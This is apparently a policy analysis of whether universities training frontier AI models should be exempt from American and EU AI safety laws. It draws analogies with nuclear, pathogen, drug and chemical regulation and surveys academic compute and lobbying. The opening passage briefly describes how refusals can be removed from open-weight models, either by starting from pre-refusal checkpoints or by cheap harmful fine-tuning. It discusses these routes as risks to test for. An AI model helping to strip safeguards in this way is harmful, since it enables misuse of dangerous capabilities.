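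A bigger limitation is that the chat tests cover only attackers who type into an ordinary chat window. The university published the weights and 380 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Some were saved before the final stages, when developers normally teach a model to refuse, and someone who wanted help with a crime could start from one of those.

Casper and colleagues write that most company reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of altered versions. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful before release. EleutherAI, with far less money, did test altered versions. Filtering its training data used less than 1 per cent of the training computation, and the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on dangerous material. But Casper and colleagues caution that an attack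 of that length might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that the filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook.

None of these non-commercial developers was close to the American threshold, and no frontier law in force in the United States required them to test anything. Their practice shows that small institutions can run large numbers of automated tests, but it is weaker evidence on whether they could carry out expert capability tests on a much stronger model.

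### Research reactors

The closest match in another field to a non-commercial exemption for AI models is in American nuclear law. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors that it needs to protect public health and safety, and it must allow "widespread and diverse research and development". The Act doesn't exempt research reactors, so a university still needs a licence, a safety analysis and inspections.

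The distinction between research and commercial reactors depends partly on money. Under the NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026), a reactor useful for research counts as commercial if the owner devotes more than 75 per cent of the reactor's yearly costs to selling energy or other services, or more than 50 per cent to selling energy. Selling research or teaching doesn't count. So a university that spends $10 million a year on its reactor could devote $7 million to making medical isotopes for sale and keep its research licence, but at $8 million it would need a commercial one. Commercial reactors require review by an expert advisory committee and mandatory hearings, and their licences last at most 40 years.

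This test would work badly for AI, because a university that released its model's weights publicly would have no sales and would still count as research, however dangerous the model was. Nuclear regulators can safely use a financial test because research reactors are also physically small. According to NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), 26 of the 30 facilities it considered keep their cores in pools or tanks of water, and 24 of those need no emergency cooling system. Some facilities have only one part-time employee. The NRC therefore abolished expiry dates for most research licences and asks for an updated safety analysis at least every five years. Most licensees also pay no annual fee, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

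A different part of the same rule is a better guide for AI law. The NRC used to separate research reactors from more heavily regulated testing facilities partly by a power limit of 10 megawatts. A federal laboratory objected that the figure was arbitrary, and the NRC agreed that power limits ignored safety features and did not accurately represent risk. Compute thresholds have the same fault. The NRC now considers whether a hypothetical accident could give someone a dose above 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. A similar test would be harder to apply to AI, because nobody can yet calculate the worst use of a model from its weights the way engineers can calculate a reactor's worst accident from its fuel and design. Copies of a model can also cause harm in many places at once, whereas damage from a reactor accident stays near the site.

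### Dangerous pathogens

American rules on the most dangerous pathogens do not exempt non-profits. The Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of germs and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Anyone who wants to keep one of them must register, name a responsible official, write a security plan and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access. Laboratories must report a theft or loss immediately.

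The regulations define an "entity" to include government agencies, academic institutions and companies, which avoids the doubt about public universities in the New York and Illinois laws. Exemptions depend on how dangerous the material is, not on what kind of institution holds it. The government can exclude a weakened strain that poses no severe threat, and small quantities of listed toxins fall outside the rules. This resembles SB 1047's limited duty exemption, except that a regulator, not the developer, decides whether a weakened strain qualifies. The rules have also burdened research, which matters when deciding how far to copy them.

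Pathogens can reproduce, so this comparison is closer than the one with reactors. It works well for weights that stay in a few secure places, where a law could require every holder to check access and report thefts, but it fails once somebody publishes them. A vial needs a courier, a freezer and a trained recipient, whereas thousands of people can download a model in an afternoon, and no agency could register them all. The pathogen list also works because scientists have studied most of the agents on it for decades. Every frontier model is new, so a university has to test it before anyone knows whether it belongs on such a list.

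### Experimental drugs

Drug law separates testing from sale more clearly than any of these fields. In the United States, a developer must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and animal results before giving a new drug to people, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. The first phase of human trials usually involves 20 to 80 people, the second up to several hundred, and the third several hundred to several thousand. The developer applies to sell the drug only after these trials.

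A university doctor who never intends to sell a drug needs the same permission for its first trial as a company does. Some studies of drugs already on the market are exempt if they don't significantly raise the risk. This is similar to exempting a university model from testing because it is weaker than existing models.

A useful lesson from drug trials is to increase exposure in steps and test before each one. The developer of a hosted model can do this by admitting 50 users, then 5,000, and can shut the service down if something goes wrong. Publishing open weights rules this out because it takes a model from a few users to everyone in a single step. The comparison with drug trials is also limited because most of the risk in a trial falls on volunteers who have agreed to it, while the victims of a cyberattack have not.

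### Research chemicals

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, scientific research that uses less than one tonne of a substance a year is exempt from the authorisation and restriction rules, according to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017). The limit applies to each legal entity, whether a company or a university. Anyone who supplies a hazardous substance to another laboratory must still classify and label it, and send a safety data sheet.

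Larger quantities used to develop a product or process can be exempt from registration for five years. The developer must notify ECHA and pay a fee, and can ask for an extension. ECHA can require that only the staff of named customers handle the substance, that the public never receives it, and that the developer collects any leftover substance for disposal.

A cap by weight makes sense for chemicals because a small amount can usually harm only a few people. Software has no equivalent, since anyone with one copy of a model can make a million more at almost no cost. A cap on the computing power used to run the model might work for a closed system, but it would stop working once others had the model's weights.

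The conditions on product research fit AI models better. A university could share a model with named partners for a fixed period, forbid them to pass it on, and send a summary of its known dangers, like a safety data sheet. The disposal condition would be the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can weigh a drum of solvent but can't prove that a partner has deleted every copy of a file.

### A schedule for one university model

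Suppose a private university trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For the first few months, only 12 researchers use it. The university then gives four partner universities access through its own servers, and it hopes to publish the weights later.

| Test | Closed | Shared with partners | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Before training: restricted accounts, an outside team tries to steal the weights, agents kept off the internet | Repeat, including partners' accounts | Keep up until the day of publication |
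| Dangerous capabilities | At checkpoints and after training, with refusals removed | Repeat if the model or the testing methods have changed | Before publication: fine-tune for harm, add tools and textbooks, test every checkpoint to be released |
| Safeguards | Limits on the model's tools | Filters, logging, and outside attempts to get round them | Only those built into the weights |
| Reliability and fairness | None | For any use that partners rely on | Publish known faults; whoever adopts the model tests it for that use |

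While the model is closed, the university compares it with the best open model, fine-tuning both for harm in the same way. On 700 questions about laboratory problems, its model scores 71 per cent and the open model 70. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the university treats the two as equal. On a large set of hacking tasks, its model scores 48 per cent and the open model 35. That lead is too big to be chance, so the university asks UK AISI to examine the model before going further.

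The institute finds that ordinary filters and monitoring would stop most misuse by a small number of known users, so the partners get access through the servers. The university also lets them fine-tune the model there and records what the altered versions can do. This helps it prepare for publication, because it learns how people would change the model while it can still switch the model off. If the partners had asked for the weights, the university should have run the open-weights tests first, in case the weights leaked as LLaMA's did.

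Nine months later, a company's new open model scores 53 per cent on the hacking tasks. The university repeats its tests with the latest fine-tuning methods, and its model scores 52 per cent. Publishing it would now add little to the hacking capability already available, and its biology results are still level with those of other open models. The university also needs a fixed limit. If the model could give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, the university should keep the weights private even if another developer has already published a similar model.

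The delay hindered research because other groups had to wait nine months to check the university's results on their own machines. The university can reduce this problem by publishing the paper, the training records and the harmless test results at the start. Charging the partners for access would change only the last row of the table, since paying users are more likely to depend on the answers.

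## How exemptions would change academic work on large models

Exempting universities from the American frontier laws would have almost no direct effect on their research for now, because no university seems to have trained a model with 10^26 operations. That could change if governments build bigger public computers. The laws might also affect academics indirectly, through the companies whose models they study and adapt. No study has measured how an AI exemption affects academic work, so the evidence is mostly predictions and experience with other rules.

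### The largest academic models

Apertus, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, probably comes closest to the thresholds. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the first 70-billion-weight model at 6.74 × 10^24 operations. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 version as the same model trained on about 2 trillion more tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the extra training took about 0.8 × 10^24 operations.

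The K2-Horizon models from Abu Dhabi are not far behind. The biggest took less computation to train than the much smaller 32-billion-weight model in *K2-Horizon*, which uses every weight for every token and trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The biggest uses only a small share of its weights for each token, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active weights when it estimates training compute.

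| Model | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion weights | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | 2.4% |
| K2-Horizon, 32 billion weights | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% | 4.6% |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion weights | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% | 7.6% |

Companies passed these levels some time ago. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, none from a university. One of the 33, GLM-4, came from Zhipu AI, a company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, so academics can also reach this scale by starting companies. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 66 times as many as Apertus 1.5. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, whereas the total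 for Apertus grew by about 12 per cent between its two versions.

Academics are more likely to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations than the American one of 10^26. The 70-billion-weight Apertus model would pass the EU threshold with another 6 trillion tokens of training, but would need about 220 trillion more to pass the American one. Under the EU AI Act's preamble, the total also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. The K2-Horizon team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of such data. If they used a model with 30 billion active weights, this would add 0.6 × 10^24 operations to the total, at the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token.

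### What most academics have

These two projects are unusual. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts one notable model from academia in 2025, against 87 from industry and five from collaborations between the two. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, using criteria such as citations and technical advances, so the count measures influence better than size. Still, the figures strongly suggest that companies now do most of this work.

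A typical academic has very little computing power by comparison. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train models) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Some groups have gained access to more since then, but they would need thousands of times more for an exemption to affect them.

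The funding gap is also large. In the computing departments that Allen and Taufer discuss, median research spending rose by about half between 2020 and 2025. Over the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the lowest-spending quarter of departments barely changed. Even $45.5 million, which covers all of a department's research, is about a third of the cost of renting computers for one training run at the American threshold.

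Academic projects also have small teams and short timelines. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) surveyed researchers and found a median of four contributors per project and an average duration of about five months. By contrast, more than 100 people worked on Apertus 1.5. A team of four would struggle to write a safety framework and follow it for years, but it is also very unlikely to train a model that needs one.

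### Public computing

Governments could bring academics closer to the thresholds by giving them larger computers. The first Apertus run took about 6 million GPU-hours, at roughly 10^22 operations per chip per year. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold would take 1,000 chip-years, and reaching the American one would take 10,000.

The table shows how long several machines would need if a single project had the whole machine:

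| Computer | Chips | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic's share in 2024 | 4 | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| Empire AI's first machine, New York | 96 | 10 years | 100 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 | 5 weeks | 11 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months |

Europe therefore already has a public machine that could, in theory, train a model at the American threshold. But hundreds of projects share such machines, and any director would find it hard to make climate scientists and physicists wait five months. The EU threshold is well within reach. Xu and colleagues report an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, enough for about 10^25 operations if the team had used it all on one run.

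Empire AI, the consortium that New York's act exempts by name, is much further from reaching 10^26 operations. Its second machine has 288 newer, faster chips but would still need more than a decade to get there. The exemption therefore has no practical effect yet, and New York would have to make the centre far larger before it did.

California has promised academics computing power without exempting them from its AI safety rules. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, presented CalCompute as a cluster for academics and start-ups. SB 53 kept CalCompute, but it only sets up a consortium to design the platform, with a report due by 1 January 2027, and even that depends on the legislature providing money. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) is therefore premature in describing the law as expanding researchers' access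 to cloud computing. If California eventually built a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, a university that used it to do so would have the same duties as any other developer with similar revenue.

The federal government's version is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, whose pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent successor, which has to serve the whole country. That is a quarter of the cost of renting the computing power for one frontier training run. *The Great American AI Act* (Stringer, 2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would have written the resource into law.

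Any benefit from an exemption would probably go to universities that are already well equipped. On the national computing resources that Allen and Taufer studied, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A small college would gain nothing directly from an exemption that starts at 10^26 operations.

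### How the laws could affect academics indirectly

Academics depend on companies even when they train their own models. Apertus's developers adapted Mistral's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), extended Nvidia's training software and used some of Nvidia's data sets. The K2-Horizon team copied the basic dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. A group with four GPUs is even more dependent, because it usually has to start from somebody else's published weights.

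An academic exemption would not help a university if companies stopped publishing those weights, because it would have no new model to work on. A company might also avoid joint projects or accept them only on stricter terms. If it had to protect a model's weights, it might allow a university to use them only on the company's own servers and exclude visiting students. Stringer expected the June draft to affect universities through procurement and research agreements, although its main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

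Of these effects, the loss of open weights would probably harm research most, but it would be hard to attribute to a safety law. Companies have been releasing more models only through paid or controlled interfaces since 2020, years before any of these laws took effect. By 2025 this was the most common kind of release on Stanford HAI's list, with 45 of 95 models, and developers had withheld the training code for 80. They had commercial reasons for these restrictions apart from any law. Comparing the number of open releases before and after a law would therefore probably overstate the law's effect.

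Current laws also give companies less reason to withhold weights than earlier bills did. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill would have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm, which is hard to judge when anyone can alter the weights. In December 2025 Axios reported, citing a person familiar with the negotiations, that New York's prohibition had been removed. A company can now publish a frontier model's weights in California or New York if it publishes the required reports and follows its own framework.

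### Professors for and against SB 1047

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm ...* that SB 1047 would "hamstring academic AI research". She conceded that academic models were then below the bill's threshold, but expected them to cross it if public investment in AI grew.

Her main argument was that the bill would indirectly harm students. The bill required a way to shut a model down, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that somebody could delete it, and that students would then lose access to the open-weight models they learn from.

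Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest text, the shutdown rule did not apply to an open model once it had left its developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also describes amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Li was therefore probably wrong about how the bill would cause harm. A weaker version of her argument is still plausible, because a company worried about liability might have decided never to publish its weights. She did not estimate how likely this was or name a research project that the bill would have stopped.

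Other academics agreed with her. Faculty and students at California universities signed an open letter against the bill, and Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* lists Ion Stoica, who directs a computing lab at Berkeley, among the critics.

Professors also supported the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The signatories were three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They pointed out that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, which was beyond all but the largest start-ups. This point applies even more strongly to universities, which they did not discuss. It is a good answer to fears about direct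 duties, but it does not address the worry about open weights. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, also replied to Li by name in *Fortune*, which had published her article nine days earlier.

People on both sides had interests beyond their teaching. Li had founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Stoica co-founded the data company Databricks. Among the supporters, Bengio and Russell lead research on AI safety, a field that could gain money and influence from such laws. Lessig had represented OpenAI employees who wanted stronger whistleblower protections, which the letter particularly praised.

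Because of these interests, the forecasts deserve less weight than a record of what universities did would, though the interests don't make anyone's argument wrong. The testimony does establish that academics disagreed, so neither side could speak for universities as a whole.

### The AI Alliance and its university members

The AI Alliance opposed New York's bill partly on behalf of academic research, even though the bill exempted universities. Its *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away* predicts that companies' laboratories might leave the state or drop their university partners, and that developers in New York would lose access to open models. In an earlier letter to legislators, the AI Alliance complained that the bill made developers liable for uses they could not control.

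The prediction about collaborations is weaker than the one about open models. A company would gain little by dropping a partner at Columbia, because the act also covers models that people use in New York. A company that planned to offer its model across the United States would have the same duties whether its research partner was in Manhattan or Boston. Dropping the partner would make sense only for an experimental model that the company never deployed in New York. The Alliance was also writing about the 2025 text, which never took effect in that form.

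Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, that the Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth and Northeastern, alongside companies such as Meta, IBM and Intel. From 23 November 2025, the Alliance ran advertisements against the bill that probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements focused on jobs rather than research. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Northeastern replied but had not commented by publication, and the others did not respond.

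New York University and Cornell belonged to the Alliance, which was fighting a bill that exempted their own research. It is difficult to tell what the universities thought of the bill. Perhaps their leaders feared indirect effects, or perhaps nobody there followed the Alliance's lobbying. A university can join such a group for the group's technical projects without having a view on every bill.

Field also lists financial and institutional ties between universities and AI companies. Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic gave 50,000 students and staff access to Claude, OpenAI paid for a journalism ethics project at New York University, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sat on OpenAI's board. These ties are reasons not to assume that universities are neutral on AI law in general, but they are a weak explanation for this campaign because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the Alliance members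 Field names.

### Apertus under the EU rules

Apertus is the best available example of academics complying with an AI law. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the date version 1.5 was placed on the EU market. The developers could have argued they were exempt as scientists, but the institute treated publication as the event that starts a provider's duties.

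The Swiss team behind Apertus would have had trouble claiming that science was the model's sole purpose. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to prepare a daily newsletter. The licence allows commercial use. The Abu Dhabi team has similar ambitions. MBZUAI (2026) advertises its largest model as "enterprise-ready" and offers it through partners such as Amazon's cloud business. An exemption that requires a purely scientific purpose would therefore probably not cover the largest academic models and would mostly help smaller experiments.

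The public summary is a short form. The institute gave the amount of text, images and audio in broad ranges, listed the main data sets and their licences, and explained how it had removed personal information and respected websites that opted out of AI training. It stated that it had not signed the EU's code of practice. It left the space for an EU representative blank, as a non-EU provider may do if it qualifies for the open-source relief.

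The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the form C for transparency and C+ for usefulness in *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The sections on public data sets and data processing got full marks. The section on web crawling got almost none, because the institute had ticked a box to confirm that crawlers were used but had given no details. A team that knows how it collected its data could presumably fill in the missing part in days rather than months.

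Paperwork was probably a small part of the burden of complying. The developers used only data with permissive licences and removed text from websites that had opted out by January 2025, even from copies of those sites made years earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they chose these filters to meet the EU AI Act's data provisions and similar rules. But EPFL's *Apertus* also mentions Swiss copyright and data protection law, and the team was itself committed to openness. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work the AI Act added, or of how much better the model would have been with the excluded text.

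The team also did more than the law required. Version 1.5 was below the threshold for systemic risk, so the team had no duty to assess dangerous capabilities, but Xu and colleagues describe manual checks before release on weapons, hacking and disinformation. To get the final models, users fill in a form in which they agree to an acceptable use policy. The form also lets the team send them updates.

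Apertus shows that a public project with more than 100 contributors and a national supercomputer can meet the EU's lighter duties and still publish its weights. It is poor evidence of whether a doctoral student with one model and no legal department could do the same. A smaller group that decided not to publish because of the Act would leave no public summary to assess, so studying only the projects that complied could make the rules look easier to meet than they are.

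### A study of anthrax and Ebola research

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the American rules on dangerous pathogens, which have no general exemption for universities. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon counted scientific papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. They also tracked who wrote the papers and which organisations worked together. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that commonly causes hospital infections but was outside the rules.

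The number of research papers rose, new scientists entered the field, and more organisations worked together than before. The work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, although some people had expected it to.

However, the cost of each paper rose sharply. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. The cost of an Ebola paper roughly doubled. More scientists also left the field and had to be replaced, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

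Grant's interviews suggest some reasons. Scientists had to record the exact volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. Money went to guards, walls and cameras. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that clearance for the most secure laboratory took about a month in 1998, but new staff now waited six to nine months just to start training at the level below.

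The fall from 17 papers per $1 million to three probably exaggerates the effect of the rules. As Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* points out, the government increased funding for this research at the same time. Suppose a field received $2 million and produced 34 papers, then received $20 million and produced 60. Output would have risen by three-quarters, but papers per $1 million would have fallen from 17 to three, even without new rules. New money often pays for buildings and training before it produces papers. Research on *Klebsiella* had no similarly large increase in funding, so a comparison with it cannot separate the effect of the funding from that of the rules. A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality or whether the rules prevented any thefts or accidents.

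The finding most relevant to AI is that co-authorship between American and foreign scientists shrank for anthrax research that involved no live, dangerous bacteria, while it grew for Ebola research. Strict rules may have discouraged collaboration even where the material was harmless, which is the kind of indirect effect that Li and the AI Alliance predicted. But the decline occurred in only one part of one field, and collaboration generally increased.

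The burdens are very different. Most of the duties that American law places on AI developers concern reporting and planning, and only a few apply to a university below the revenue threshold. Even a careful testing programme costs around 1 per cent as much as a frontier training run. The current laws seem unlikely to make AI research twice as expensive, let alone five times. The comparison would be closer if a law required background checks for everyone with access to a model's weights, because universities rely on students and foreign visitors for much of their research.

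### How to measure an AI exemption

Researchers will be able to use New York's act as a partial test of how exemptions affect academic work after it takes effect on 1 January 2027, because it exempts universities in the state but not those elsewhere. They can't yet learn much about direct effects this way, because they would need to compare several universities with frontier models inside New York with several outside it, and no university has one.

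The AI Alliance's claim about collaborations is easier to check. A researcher could count the papers that people at New York universities write with company laboratories each year, and compare the total with that for similar universities in Massachusetts. If New York's total fell from 200 to 190 and Massachusetts's from 220 to 209, both would have fallen by 5 per cent, and New York's act would be an unlikely cause. If only New York's total fell, the Alliance would have a much better case. The researcher would have to start collecting data soon, because the federal FRONTIER Act could replace the state law before it has been in force long enough to study.
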